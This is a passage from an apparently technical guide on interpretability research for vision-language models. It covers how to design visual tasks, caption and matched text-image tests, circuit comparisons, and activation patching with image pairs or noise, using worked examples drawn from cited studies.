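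In earlier experiments, people could tell whether such surfaces were convex or concave about 86% of the time, but were at chance when the picture covered only 5 degrees of their field of view. An average over all conditions would have hidden this drop. The VLMs were near chance throughout. When asked for the slant in degrees, they mostly gave a few round values, such as 0 or 45. Finetuning raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy on convex and concave surfaces from 50% to 96.8%. The untuned models would be poor subjects for a circuit search on this task because they perform near chance.

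**Fine geometry.** Rotating a character doesn't change its name, but names can still reveal the answer if the wrong options are different characters. Qiu and colleagues asked whether rotating one image could produce the other, and used a different character whenever the answer was no. With familiar letters, a model can reject a K as a rotated C by name alone. In one reasoning trace, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the letter C before judging its rotation. A mirror image of the same character would be a better wrong option, if the character isn't symmetrical.

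Accuracy alone can also mislead. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 51% on the handwritten characters by almost always answering "no". It was right on 99.96% of the different pairs and 2.06% of the rotated ones.

**Texture.** Natural textures often have names, such as "braided". *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues, 2026) uses three algorithms to generate artificial textures from photographs in 47 named classes. The simplest reproduces correlations between neighbouring pixels and yields patterns of black and white squares with no recognisable content. The second matches statistics at several scales, in greyscale. The third matches correlations inside an image classifier and preserves much of what makes the original recognisable, so its textures are the least suitable for a dataset that needs to avoid nameable content.

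De Paolis and colleagues showed 51 participants three greyscale textures for 200 milliseconds and asked them to pick the odd one out. All three textures came from the "braided" class, but one was made differently. A viewer could still label the odd one in words, as "the blocky one". A stricter test would use a single algorithm and change only its settings.

For any of these content types, a second group of people can test whether words are enough. One person describes the reference within the chosen word limit, without seeing the options, and another tries to choose the answer from the description. The content is suitable if people who see both images do well and those who read only the description do little better than chance.

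### Whether naming counts as seeing

The word "star" appears nowhere in the question, so a model that labels a star must get the label from the pixels. People also recognise familiar letters without comparing their curves one by one. Nameable content can therefore be suitable, depending on what the experiment is meant to explain.

Experiments on recognition, such as how image patches lead to the word "star", need nameable content, while experiments on how a model compares two shapes need content without names. Names usually help in experiments on reasoning about what the model has perceived. For example, a study of how a model works out which of two animals is heavier depends on the model recognising both animals reliably, and unfamiliar shapes would only add perceptual errors. Its results wouldn't support a claim about visual comparison, however.

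Content without names also has a drawback, because a mechanism found with it may play little part in ordinary images. Zhang identified 32 attention heads in Qwen3-VL-8B through which the second image's tokens attend to the first image. Scrambling these heads' attention patterns reduced accuracy by about 18 points on squiggles and 32 on two views of a scene, but only about 3 on parts of different objects. An experimenter who used only squiggles could easily have overestimated the heads' role in matching photographs.

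Running the same experiment on nameable and unnameable shapes, matched in size and line thickness, would help show which findings depend on labels. The model has to do well on both versions, which may require finetuning, and any circuit found is then a circuit in the finetuned model. When Zhang finetuned the attention layers throughout several models to match object parts, the training changed where the same small set of heads attended. Copying only that change into the original models recovered 21% to 51% of the improvement, so much of what the finetuned models did was new or depended on other components.

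## Comparing the image with a text version of the same problem

A dataset builder can find out how much of a task depends on visual detail by replacing the picture with words. In a caption test, one model describes the picture and a text-only model tries to answer from the description. This is mainly useful for selecting questions. In a matched design, the builder prepares a text version that contains everything needed for the answer, then gives the same VLM the problem as an image, as text and as both. This helps researchers compare what happens inside the model across the three formats.

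### The caption test

Yan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *See2Think*, used a caption test to assemble 1,200 problems about diagrams, 3D scenes and real-world situations. For each candidate question, a captioning model received the image and the question and was told to describe the visible evidence but not to answer. A second model then tried five times to answer from the question and the caption. If at least three attempts were correct, Yan and colleagues dropped the question.

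This rule protects a question from removal after one lucky guess, but it is lenient towards questions that text can answer some of the time. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of removal is

P(removed) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

At p = 0.4, this probability is 0.32, so about two thirds of such questions would stay in the dataset. Dropping a question after a single success would remove 92% of them. That stricter rule suits open answers, which are hard to guess, but with four options, lucky guesses would be enough to remove most questions.

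A question can also pass a caption test because it is too hard for any model to answer, even with the image. In the robot manipulation category, the four VLMs that Yan and colleagues tested scored only 1% or 2% when reasoning from the original image. To filter out such questions, a builder can also run them with the image, and keep only those that the model answers correctly from the image but not from the caption. *MoGround* (2026) similarly has a model answer each question from the image, from the text and from both, then drops the questions whose three answers don't point clearly to one source.

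### Whether the captioner saw the question

An example from *Seeing Is Not Reasoning* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows why the captioner's instructions matter. The picture shows a few coloured solids, including a small yellow cube partly hidden behind another cube, and the question asks for the yellow object's shape. The caption covers the whole scene and describes the yellow object as apparently "cylindrical or rounded". A VLM answered "a cube" from the image and "a cylinder" from the caption, so the question seems to require vision. A captioner given the question would probably have described the yellow object more carefully. If it had written "a yellow cube", the question would have failed the test for requiring vision.

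| Captioner | If the text model succeeds | If the text model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Has not seen the question | A general description happens to contain the answer | The description may have left out a detail that words could easily express |
| Has seen the question | Words can express the evidence that the question needs | Words may be inadequate, which is stronger evidence that the task requires vision |

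In either case, a failure can also mean that the captioner misperceived the picture or that the text model reasoned badly.

Yan and colleagues' captioner saw the question, so their test is stricter than the description-proof requirement defined earlier, which assumed a writer who hadn't seen it. It is also harder to run without the caption giving away the answer. If the question is how many arrows point to the fox, a description of the relevant evidence is very likely to include the number. The captioner then does the counting, and the text model only copies the result. Questions that require combining several visible facts are less affected, because the text model still has to combine them.

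*CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much information is lost when the captioner doesn't know the question. Its 33,027 multiple-choice questions about 657 images exclude those that a text-only model could answer without a caption. Various VLMs described the images, and a text-only model, Qwen2.5-72B, answered from the descriptions. The table shows how many points its accuracy fell below the VLM's when the VLM answered from the image.

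| Author of the captions | Photographs | Documents | Shopping pages | Scenes for robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.3 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 4.9 | 17.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.4 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 29.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 34.1 | 28.7 | 25.0 | 41.8 |

Part of each difference may come from the change of model, since Qwen2.5-72B gave all the caption-based answers. But the comparison between captioners is fair, and it shows that a weak captioner makes questions seem to depend on the image more than they do. With captioners told simply to describe the image in detail, Qwen2.5-72B scored 90.3 using GPT-5's captions and 66.0 using LLaVA-OneVision's on the same questions. A dataset builder should therefore use the best captioner available, even if the model under study is small.

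Longer captions help up to a point. Performance was 33.8 points higher with captions averaging 317 words than with captions averaging 21 words, but extending them to 471 words added only 0.35 points. Giving the captioner a list of aspects to cover, such as colour and spatial relations, is not a substitute for showing it the question. Compared with simply asking for a long description, the list reduced performance in 23 of 25 categories, because the models tended to fill it in like a form.

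### What a good score from captions means

In *Seeing Is Not Reasoning*, the same VLM answered from the image and from the caption, which removes the change of model. The experiment covered eight open VLMs and nine benchmarks, with InternVL3-14B writing all the captions. In roughly a third of the 72 combinations, the VLM did at least as well with the caption as with the image. The main measure for this comparison, Caption Substitution, is the share of accuracy lost with the caption:

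(accuracy with image − accuracy with caption) / accuracy with image

The formula also counts correct answers that needed neither the image nor the caption, so a value near zero may not mean that the caption can replace the image. The table gives approximate accuracies for MMMU, a benchmark of college exam questions, calculated from the published ratios.

| Model | With image | With caption | With neither | Caption Substitution |
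|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-14B | 57.4 | 53.1 | 49.0 | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56.2 | 53.4 | 44.3 | 4.9% |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 45.3 | 57.2 | 47.6 | −26.2% |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 27.3 | 39.6 | 35.2 | −45.1% |

The image raised InternVL3-14B's accuracy by 8.4 points, and the caption alone raised it by 4.1, so the caption replaced about half of what the image contributed. This share of the vision gap is more useful to a dataset builder than the relative loss in accuracy, which was only 7.5%, partly because the image added so little in the first place. The share becomes unreliable, though, when the gap is only a few points.

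The caption raised InternVL3.5-30B's accuracy by almost 10 points, while the image slightly lowered it. The questions evidently benefit from visual information, but this model uses that information well only when it is given in words. A caption that beats the image can therefore indicate that the model uses images badly rather than that the question needs no image. Captions can also help a small model because a larger model has already extracted the visual information, as with the 1-billion-parameter models here.

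### One problem in three forms

Captions vary in what they leave out, so a model may perform differently on a caption and an image because the caption is missing information. A matched design tries to remove this cause by giving both versions the same information. *TraVLR* (2021), an early example, tested models' reasoning about a scene shown as an image, a caption or both. Models trained with both learned to rely on the caption. They did about as well with the caption alone as with both, but scored close to chance with the image alone.

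IsoBench, a 2024 benchmark, posed the same problems as images and as text. For example, models had to find the winner of a board game from either a picture or a description of the board. According to *Seeing Is Not Reasoning*, VLMs systematically scored higher on the text versions.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Truly Perform Vision Reasoning?*, introduced a more tightly controlled benchmark, CrossMath. Each problem is a grid of crossing equations with some numbers missing, like an arithmetical crossword. They collected 250 puzzles from an online generator and converted the pictures into text tables. The colours of the cells showed which held given numbers, operators or blanks, a VLM read the contents, and people checked every table. They also drew each puzzle in four visual styles. The instructions were the same for all three forms of input. Qwen3.5-Plus achieved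 these results, in per cent:

| Input | Missing numbers correct | Whole puzzles correct |
|---|---|---|
| Text table | 97.3 | 92.8 |
| Text table and image | 85.2 | 74.8 |
| Image | 35.7 | 12.4 |

When the model receives both the table and the image, the image adds no information. A model could ignore the image and score 92.8%, but accuracy with both inputs was 18 points lower. A researcher who adds a written description to help the model could therefore end up studying interference between the text and the image.

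Xu and colleagues argue that misreading the picture isn't the main cause of the low score with images. They give three reasons:

- The models made few errors when asked to transcribe the pictures into tables.
- Finetuning on images greatly improved performance, so the necessary visual information must have been available.
- Accuracy fell sharply for numbers that required more steps to work out, although the picture stayed the same.

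The transcription result is good evidence, although a model may read less accurately while solving a puzzle than while transcribing it. The finetuning result is ambiguous. Finetuning raised the share of whole puzzles that Qwen3.5-9B solved from 3.2% to 50.4% with images and from 44.0% to 76.4% with text. Because it improved with text too, the model learned something about solving the puzzles in general, but it could also have learned to read the pictures better.

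The argument from the number of steps is weak because reading errors accumulate too. Suppose a model reads each number correctly 90% of the time. It would read both numbers needed for a one-step answer correctly 81% of the time, but all five numbers needed for a four-step answer only 59% of the time.

A further condition can separate reading from what comes after it. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) compares three inputs: the original text, the text extracted from the image, and the image itself. The total loss then splits into two parts:

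Loss from reading = accuracy on original text − accuracy on extracted text

Remaining loss = accuracy on extracted text − accuracy on image

If a model scored 90% on the original text, 87% on text extracted from the image and 70% on the image itself, reading errors would explain 3 points of the 20-point gap between the original text and the image. *Seeing Isn't Enough* made this comparison on mathematics problems and found that the models could recover the content from the image but reasoned worse when working directly from the image.

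Models may score lower on the image version partly because they write less when the problem is an image. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) found that they produced much shorter outputs and skipped the step-by-step calculation. Training them on images paired with reasoning from the text versions raised their accuracy on images to the level of text or higher. An experimenter who compares the two versions should therefore check the length of the written reasoning, or require a one-word answer in both.

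A matched design also limits what a dataset can contain. It needs content that words capture completely, such as numbers in a grid, so it can't use squiggles or other shapes without names. It can show how a model handles the same information in an image and in text, but not how it handles visual information that has no practical text version.

### Five matched tasks and their circuits

Nikankin and colleagues used matched tasks to compare circuits. The table shows the percentage accuracy of their three VLMs on the text version, then the picture version.

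| Task | Text version | Picture version | Qwen2-VL-7B | Pixtral-12B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | List of seven objects | Generated picture of objects | 79.3 / 70.9 | 49.3 / 66.1 | 89.3 / 73.4 |
| Arithmetic | Typed calculation | The calculation printed on white | 99.2 / 67.6 | 25.7 / 22.7 | 99.0 / 87.5 |
| Colour by position | Colours listed in order | Rendered scene with four objects | 86.8 / 74.2 | 77.4 / 80.6 | 76.1 / 46.0 |
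| Factual recall | Name of a person or landmark | Photograph of the person or landmark | 73.5 / 68.1 | 83.4 / 45.0 | 80.7 / 66.5 |
| Mood of a scene | Short description | Picture generated from a description | 97.4 / 92.6 | 98.3 / 69.7 | 98.7 / 92.6 |

They used only prompts that asked for a one-word answer and followed a template, so that each position always held the same kind of token. They divided every prompt into the data (the list or picture), the question and the last token. For factual recall, they removed photographs that revealed the answer, such as one of a basketball player holding a ball, because the model could have named the sport without recognising the person.

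Testing every attention head and neuron by patching would have taken too long, so they estimated the effects from gradients, which measure how sensitive an output is to small changes. For each component, they took the difference between its values on a prompt and on the random prompt paired with it, then multiplied that difference by the component's average gradient at five points between the two inputs. They used 75% of the prompts to rank the components by this estimate and the other 25% to test circuits of increasing size.

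To calculate a circuit's faithfulness, write L for how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the paired prompt's answer, measured as the difference between their raw scores. Averaged over prompts, faithfulness is

F = (L_circuit − L_none) / (L_full − L_none)

L_full comes from the intact model, L_circuit from the model with only the circuit intact, and L_none from the model with every component's value replaced by its value on the paired prompt. Suppose a picture of three bananas is paired with a picture of five. The intact model scores "three" 6 higher than "five", so L_full is 6. The fully replaced model scores "five" 4 higher than "three", so L_none is −4. If the model with only the circuit intact scores "three" 4.5 higher than "five", faithfulness is (4.5 + 4)/(6 + 4), or 85%, which passes the 80% threshold.

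The circuits weren't always small. Pixtral's contained 20% of all components for four of the five picture tasks. The search considered only the first digit of multi-digit answers, so the arithmetic circuits don't explain how the models complete a longer number.

Nikankin and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of components they shared by the number that appeared in at least one of them. They adjusted the result so that 0% is the overlap expected from random circuits of the same size and 100% is a perfect match. The average overlap was 18%. It was close to zero for the components that processed the list or picture, 12% at the question and 38% at the last token.

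The swaps suggest that the models' machinery for pictures and text is less separate than this result alone would imply. With a picture as input, for instance, the experimenters kept intact the components that the text circuit used at the question's tokens, instead of the picture circuit's own. Such swaps did little harm at the question or the last token, but swapping the components that processed the list or picture did no better than using random ones.

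Low overlap with the text circuit isn't enough to show that an image circuit is visual, because different components can perform the same function. Stronger evidence would be that the text circuit's components fail when they replace the image circuit's components on pictures. The evidence for such a failure is less precise at the image tokens than elsewhere. A word in a list has no corresponding image patch, so the experimenters had to ignore position and treat each swapped component as active throughout the list or picture.

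To find out why accuracy was lower on pictures, they compared the vectors of the image tokens with those of the matching text at each layer. The two became more similar in later layers, but by then the question tokens and the last token had already received most of their information from the picture. This suggested that the image tokens become text-like too late for the model to make full use of them.

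To test this, they used back-patching. They ran the model on a picture, recorded the image tokens' vectors at a later layer, and inserted them at an earlier layer in a second run. This raised accuracy on pictures by 4.6 points on average and closed about 32% of the gap to text. It also raised accuracy by 3.2 to 4.6 points on 3,000 questions from a standard benchmark of photographs.

Back-patching gives the model extra layers of processing, which could have helped by itself. But the same procedure gave smaller gains on text than on images in about 79% of the settings, which supports the idea that timing matters. The size of the improvement is less certain because it is reported for the best combination of layers for each model and task, and searching many combinations tends to find some that do well by luck. Factual recall also hardly improved in two of the models, so late alignment can't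 explain the whole gap.

### Tasks that test reading more than seeing

The arithmetic task shows large black characters on a plain white background. It passes a blind test because a model needs the image to answer, but the model only has to recognise the characters and then do the same calculation as in the text version. A circuit for this task may show how a VLM reads printed digits, but it shows little about how the model perceives colour, position or shape. CrossMath also mostly requires reading, although the model has to follow the grid's layout too.

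Performance on printed text varies too much between models to be a measure of vision in general. In *VISTA-Bench* (2026), replacing typed text with a picture of the text lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by 1.6 points and GPT-5.2's by 11.7. *VisTIRA* (2026) found a gap of 1.1 points for Qwen3-VL-4B on mathematics problems, compared with 5.4 for the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a larger set. A newer model may read text in an image almost as well as typed text and still fail at other visual tasks, such as matching two outlines.

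Reading tasks are useful for studying what happens after perception. For example, van Sprang (2026) built equation puzzles from digits, the letters A to E and basic operators, characters that most models read almost perfectly. If a model does worse on pictures of these puzzles than on the text versions, poor character recognition is unlikely to be the reason.

The other four tasks depend more on seeing, but they differ in how well their versions match:

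- **Counting** requires the model to find separate objects in a picture. The text version gives each object its own word, so it has already done the separating.
- **Colour by position** requires the model to work out the order of objects in a 3D scene. The text version states the order.
- **Factual recall** adds a step to the picture version, because the model must recognise the person or landmark before it can recall anything. A name removes that step, so the two versions don't contain the same information in the same sense as a CrossMath puzzle.
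- **Mood** may depend on recognising only a few things, such as a child running through flowers, and then judging them much as it would judge a description.

The average overlap of 18% covers all five tasks, so it isn't an estimate of the overlap for visual perception alone. A researcher interested in perception should report the counting and colour-by-position tasks separately. Replacing the digits in the arithmetic task with groups of dots to count and add would turn it into a test of perception. The text version could still give the numbers, so the difference between versions would include perceiving how many dots there are.

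### Why the text version must run in the same VLM

Many VLMs start from an existing language model. Training on images can change how that model handles text, so the original may be a poor choice for the text version, even though it has never processed an image. *Seeing to Generalize* (Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues, 2026) studied this change for binding, which is how a model keeps track of what belongs together, such as a colour and a shape.

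In this task, the model is given "red circle, green triangle", followed by "circle: item a, triangle: item b", and must identify the red item. It can do this by position, because the red object came first, or symbolically, by connecting the word "red" to "circle" wherever they appear. Both methods work on short lists, but counting positions tends to fail on lists longer than any in training.

Buzeta and colleagues trained a small 12-layer model on text lists of up to eight objects and tested it on lists of up to 32. It averaged 37.2% on the longer lists. They then continued training with pictures of the objects in place of their descriptions, and finally with a mixture of 80% text and 20% pictures. The resulting models averaged 69.5% on the same text-only test, though they had never trained on more than eight objects.

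To see which method each model used, the experimenters patched between prompts for which the positional and symbolic methods would give different answers. The text-only model relied almost entirely on position in its last layer, whereas the model trained on pictures mainly used the symbolic method, even with text. A likely reason is that an object can appear anywhere in a picture, so its location doesn't help to identify it.

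Pictures also produce many more tokens than short lists, so the benefit might have come from practice with long inputs. To check this, Buzeta and colleagues trained the text-only model with meaningless tokens inserted between the objects. Its score on long lists rose to 57.5%, so length explains part of the benefit but apparently not all of it.

Released models show the same tendency to different degrees. On a similar text-only task, Qwen3-VL models averaged 63.5% accuracy and the corresponding Qwen3 language models 48.2%. The ratio of symbolic to positional binding was 2.46 in the VLM tested and 1.82 in its language model. In the older Qwen2 generation, the ratio rose only from 1.38 to 1.50, and accuracy was nearly the same. The released models may also differ in other parts of their training, so the small model is better evidence of cause and effect.

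Suppose Qwen3-VL uses mainly symbolic binding on pictures, while Qwen3 uses more positional binding on text. The difference could come from the visual input or from Qwen3-VL's training. Running the text version in Qwen3-VL would distinguish the two explanations. If Qwen3-VL also binds symbolically on text, the difference would come from its training.

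## Making pairs of images that differ in one respect

A matched text version can only contain what words can express, so to study squiggles, depth or texture, a researcher can keep the text fixed and change the picture. An image pair is two images that share one question, differ in one respect and have different answers. For example, images of a red cube and a blue cube make a pair for the question "What colour is the cube?"

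A model can't get both images in a pair right by guessing from the text alone, because the text is identical and the correct answers differ. The pair also provides the two runs that activation patching needs, one to copy activations from and one to copy them into.

How well image pairs detect a blind model, one that answers without using the image, depends on how the pairs are scored. Suppose the correct answer is "red" for one image in each pair and "blue" for the other. A blind model that always answers "red" is right on half of the individual images but never on both images in a pair. A blind model that answers at random, choosing "red" with probability p and "blue" with probability q, gets both right with probability pq, which can't exceed 0.25 because p and q add up to at most 1. The builder should therefore take the model's most likely answer for each image and report pair accuracy,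 the share of pairs in which both answers are right, so that any blind model scores zero.

### The complementary images of VQA v2

*Yin and Yang* (2015) introduced pairs of clip-art scenes for yes/no questions. Annotators edited a scene until the answer changed, usually by moving, removing or slightly altering one or two objects. *Graph-Structured Representations for Visual Question Answering* (2016) pointed out that accuracy over these pairs was the only measure on which blind models scored zero.

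Goyal and colleagues built VQA v2 (2017) by looking for a second photograph for each question, since photographs were harder to edit then. They used an image classifier to find the 24 photographs most similar to the original. A crowd worker chose one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. For "What is the woman doing?", the second photograph had to show a woman doing something else. Ten other workers then answered the question about the new photograph, and their most common answer became the label.

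Pairing balances the answers to each question separately, which is stricter than balancing them over the whole dataset. Even if "yes" and "no" were equally common overall, a model could still often guess the answer from the question alone. In the original VQA dataset, the answer was "yes" for 98% of questions starting "Is there a clock" and "no" for 69% of those starting "Is the man standing".

The procedure often failed, however. For 22% of the questions, workers found no suitable photograph among the 24. Sometimes the object was too small to affect the similarity search, and sometimes workers needed a photograph of something rare, such as a banana that isn't yellow. In about 9% of cases, the ten workers gave the same answer for the second photograph as for the first.

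A network given only the questions scored 48.2% on the old dataset and 41.4% on the new one. Training it on the new dataset raised the second score to 43.0%. It could still score this well because the standard measure counts each photograph separately, and because the questions without a partner stayed in the dataset. The best network with access to the images dropped almost as much before retraining, from 60.4% to 54.2%, so it had evidently relied on some of the same regularities.

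Experimenters who use pairs from VQA v2 should keep only those whose two images have different answers, and score them by pair accuracy. Later benchmarks such as NaturalBench are designed to be scored by groups of images.

### Patching between two pictures

When an experimenter patches values from the run on the blue cube into the run on the red cube, the restoration score measures how far the answer moves towards "blue". Salazar and colleagues calculate it as follows:

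R = (P_patched − P_original) / (P_other − P_original)

Each P is the probability of the other picture's answer, here "blue". Suppose "blue" has a probability of 0.02 in the original run on the red cube, 0.92 in the run on the blue cube, and 0.65 in the red run after the patch. Then

R = (0.65 − 0.02) / (0.92 − 0.02) = 0.63 / 0.90 = 0.70

The patch has moved the answer 70% of the way to "blue". Salazar and colleagues set scores below 0 to 0 and scores above 1 to 1. Scores outside this range can arise when the denominator is tiny, which also makes scores within the range unreliable. If "blue" had a probability of 0.40 on the red cube and 0.44 on the blue one, a chance increase of 0.04 would count as full restoration.

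Probabilities also make some effects hard to see. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend comparing the model's raw scores for the two answers, before it converts them into probabilities. The table applies both measures to the cubes, assuming that the probabilities of "red" and "blue" add up to 1.

| Probability of "blue" after the patch | Score from probabilities | Score from raw scores |
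|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0.001 | −0.02 | −0.48 |

The two measures agree on the strong patch, differ on the weak one, and differ most on the last, which works against "blue". The probability of "blue" starts at 0.02, so it can barely fall, and an experimenter who uses probabilities would probably overlook a component like this.

The model may also give a high probability to a word that the experimenter didn't expect. Salazar and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-4B where a shape was in a picture, with top, bottom, left and right as the valid answers. After one type of patch, it answered "center" in 399 of 400 cases, and the average restoration score was only 0.08. Yet the correct answer was the most probable of the four valid ones every time. Listing the options in the prompt raised the score to 0.80, although this can also change how the model processes a picture.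 It is safer to report the ranking of the valid answers along with the score.

Patching on a pair can only find components that respond to the difference between its members. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that deal with the person, but not those that register that the answer should be a country. Likewise, patching between the images of the two cubes can show where the model carries colour, but not how it finds the cube or works out that the question is about colour. Studying how it finds the cube would require other pairs, such as images in which a red cube and a blue ball trade places.

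Copying values from the blue run into the red run tests whether they are sufficient to produce "blue", while copying in the other direction tests whether the values being replaced were necessary for it. If two attention heads both carry the colour, replacing the values of only one may leave the answer as "blue" and make that head look unimportant. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) patches in both directions on pairs of safe and unsafe images. It also mixes the two runs' values in different proportions, from 25% to full replacement, which can show whether the answer changes gradually or all at once.

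### Semantic pairs or noise

An experimenter can avoid making a second picture by adding random noise to the image tokens until the model can no longer answer, then restoring parts of the clean run to see which ones bring back the answer. This is convenient, but the model was not trained on such inputs.

Zhang and Nanda showed in a small language model how noise can distort the result. The model had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Certain attention heads copy the right name, and on ordinary sentences they gave it 58% of their attention. When Zhang and Nanda replaced one name with another, the heads attended to the names as before, but with the two names' roles exchanged. When they added noise instead, the heads gave 26% of their attention to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring the earlier heads that guide the copying heads brought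 back the model's full preference for the right name after a replacement, but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda therefore prefer replacement, though they accept noise where no suitable replacement exists.

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, brought this idea to images. Their method, NOTICE, uses semantic image pairs, in which the pictures differ in one labelled property. They took them from three existing datasets:

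- SVO-Probes has photographs labelled with a subject, verb and object. A puppy lying on grass could be paired with a goat lying on grass.
- MIT-States has objects in different states, such as modern and ancient buildings.
- The facial expressions dataset has small greyscale photographs of faces showing seven emotions.

Every question offered two options, such as "Is this person feeling happy or angry?" The experimenters used 500 samples per task and put the correct option first in half of them. They patched LLaVA 1.5 and BLIP, an older model that uses cross-attention layers to bring image information into its text processing.

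With semantic pairs, patching the feed-forward blocks (the parts of each layer that contain the neurons) had the largest effects in the middle layers, but with noise, only the last layers had large effects. An experimenter using noise might have concluded that these models determine the answer only in the last layers.

Golovanevsky and colleagues consider the pairs more reliable, partly because earlier studies had also found middle layers important and replacing words in the question gave a similar pattern. Agreement with expectations is limited evidence, since nobody knows the true mechanism. Pairs made by editing a single photograph gave nearly the same pattern as the separate photographs in SVO-Probes, which is stronger evidence because it makes differences in background a less likely explanation for the result.

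The position of the patch also mattered. In LLaVA, patching individual attention heads at the word for the right answer changed the model's preference by at most 0.016 on average. Patching them at the marker that opens the model's turn changed it by up to 0.4. An experimenter who patched only at the answer word could have wrongly concluded that no single head mattered.

Salazar and colleagues used both methods on drawings of single shapes. When they copied the values of all the question's tokens from a run on one shape into a run on another, Qwen3-VL-4B never changed its answer. When they copied the same tokens into a run on a picture of pure noise, the model gave the right answer every time. The second shape's picture was still supplying its own answer, while the noise supplied none. The pair of shapes therefore tested what the model ordinarily uses, and the noise tested what it can use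 when the picture provides no answer.

Noise still has uses that pairs can't easily replace. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied what happens inside a model when it reports an object that isn't there. They gave five VLMs 1,000 questions each from the hardest part of POPE, which asks about absent objects that often appear alongside the visible ones. They added noise at three times the normal variation of the image tokens, which reduced accuracy to about 50%, the chance level. They then restored one attention or feed-forward block at a time.

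Some blocks favoured the right answer more strongly when the model had originally answered correctly, and Liu and colleagues called these the grounding pathway. They called blocks with the opposite pattern the hallucination pathway. Weakening the hallucination pathway on pictures without noise reduced false reports of objects by 40% to 76% and lowered accuracy by at most 2 points. Weakening randomly chosen blocks didn't help. The components found using noise therefore also affect behaviour on ordinary pictures.

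It is less clear whether these components have much to do with vision. In Llama 3.2 Vision, false reports fell from 18.4% to 4.4% of the questions about absent objects, while overall accuracy barely changed (84.8% to 84.6%). If half of the test questions were about objects that were present, as in the smaller set used to choose the settings, correct "yes" answers to those questions must have dropped from about 88% to 74%. The model apparently became more likely to say "no", which doesn't require better use of the picture. Pairs of pictures with and without the object would help, because saying "no" more often can't by itself raise pair accuracy.

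Liu and colleagues also found that restoring the grounding pathway pushed the model towards the wrong answer on questions it had originally got wrong. They conclude that these components had come to carry the language model's bias. But restoring values from a clean run tends to bring back that run's answer, whether right or wrong, so the method may explain part of the reversal.

| | Image pairs | Noise |
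|---|---|---|
| Needs a second picture | Yes | No |
| Input resembles training data | Yes, if the pair is well made | No |
| What it can trace | The one property that differs | Any visual information |
| Questions the model gets wrong | Usually excluded | Can be included |
| Main risk | A hidden second difference | A mechanism that the model doesn't ordinarily use |

Pairs are the better default for studying how a model handles a particular visual property. Noise is reasonable when no partner image exists or when the errors are the subject. The strength of the noise then needs checking, because Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a language model can recover the right answer if the noise is only slightly too weak. It also helps to use ordinary pictures to test any components found, as Liu and colleagues did.

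### Four ways to make a pair

No method changes exactly one thing. The table gives the main unintended difference that each brings, with a check for it.

| Method | Unintended difference | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Rendering | Brightness, area or position changes along with the answer | Try to predict the answer from these quantities alone |
| Horizontal flip | Text, clothing and every other object are mirrored too | Ask about something that a flip doesn't change, such as colour |
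| Inpainting | Faint changes across the whole picture, and visible flaws | Replace the object with another of the same kind and patch between the versions |
| Matching photographs | Background, lighting, camera angle and size | Cover the object and see whether the model still prefers the right answer |

**Rendering** gives the most control. Salazar and colleagues drew six shapes in six colours on a three-by-three grid. To test recognition, they changed the shape and kept its colour and position. A star may still cover less of the image than a circle, but a builder can correct for this by varying the sizes until the two shapes' ranges of area overlap.

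Their pairs for spatial relations have a subtler problem. One of the two shapes is always in the centre, so "above" always means the top of the picture, and a model could answer from the position of one shape without comparing the two. Qwen3-VL-4B processed questions about relations and positions differently, so it may not have used this shortcut, but the pairs can't rule it out. Moving both shapes around the grid would fix the problem, because a shape near the top would then sometimes be below the other one.

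**Flipping** a photograph easily swaps left and right while keeping the same objects and lighting. Salazar and colleagues did this for questions about relations and positions, and took similar accuracy on originals and flips as a sign that flipping made the task no harder. But *Visual Chirality* (2020) found that neural networks are surprisingly good at telling whether a photograph has been mirrored. They can use text, watches, shirt collars and faces, as well as subtler traces left by cameras and JPEG compression, so removing photographs that contain text is not enough. A builder should also make flipped pictures equally common among "left" and "right" answers, so that recognising a flip doesn't help predict the answer.

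**Inpainting** uses an image generator to redraw one region of a photograph. Golovanevsky and colleagues used it to move a man from sand to a chair, but some of their edits changed more than they wanted or added flaws such as extra fingers. Many generators also make less visible changes to fine detail outside the edited region, because they compress and reconstruct the whole image. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) traced these changes to the compression step by running real photographs through it without editing them.

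One remedy is to paste the original pixels back everywhere outside the edited region. Another is to run both images through the same process. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) has the generator redraw the source image too, so neither image is an untouched photograph.

A builder can test what remains with a placebo pair, for example by replacing a red cube with another red cube. Patching between the two should hardly affect the answer. The restoration score's denominator would be close to zero here, so the experimenter should measure the change in probability directly.

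Generators also handle some edits much better than others. In the same work on training priors, 88.9% of the colour images passed inspection, but only 38.5% of those for spatial relations and 36.4% of those for counting. At the counting rate, getting 100 usable images takes about 275 attempts. The images that pass may also show unusually simple scenes. *VisMin* (2024) automatically drops an edited image if questions about it don't get the intended answers, then has people check the rest in four steps.

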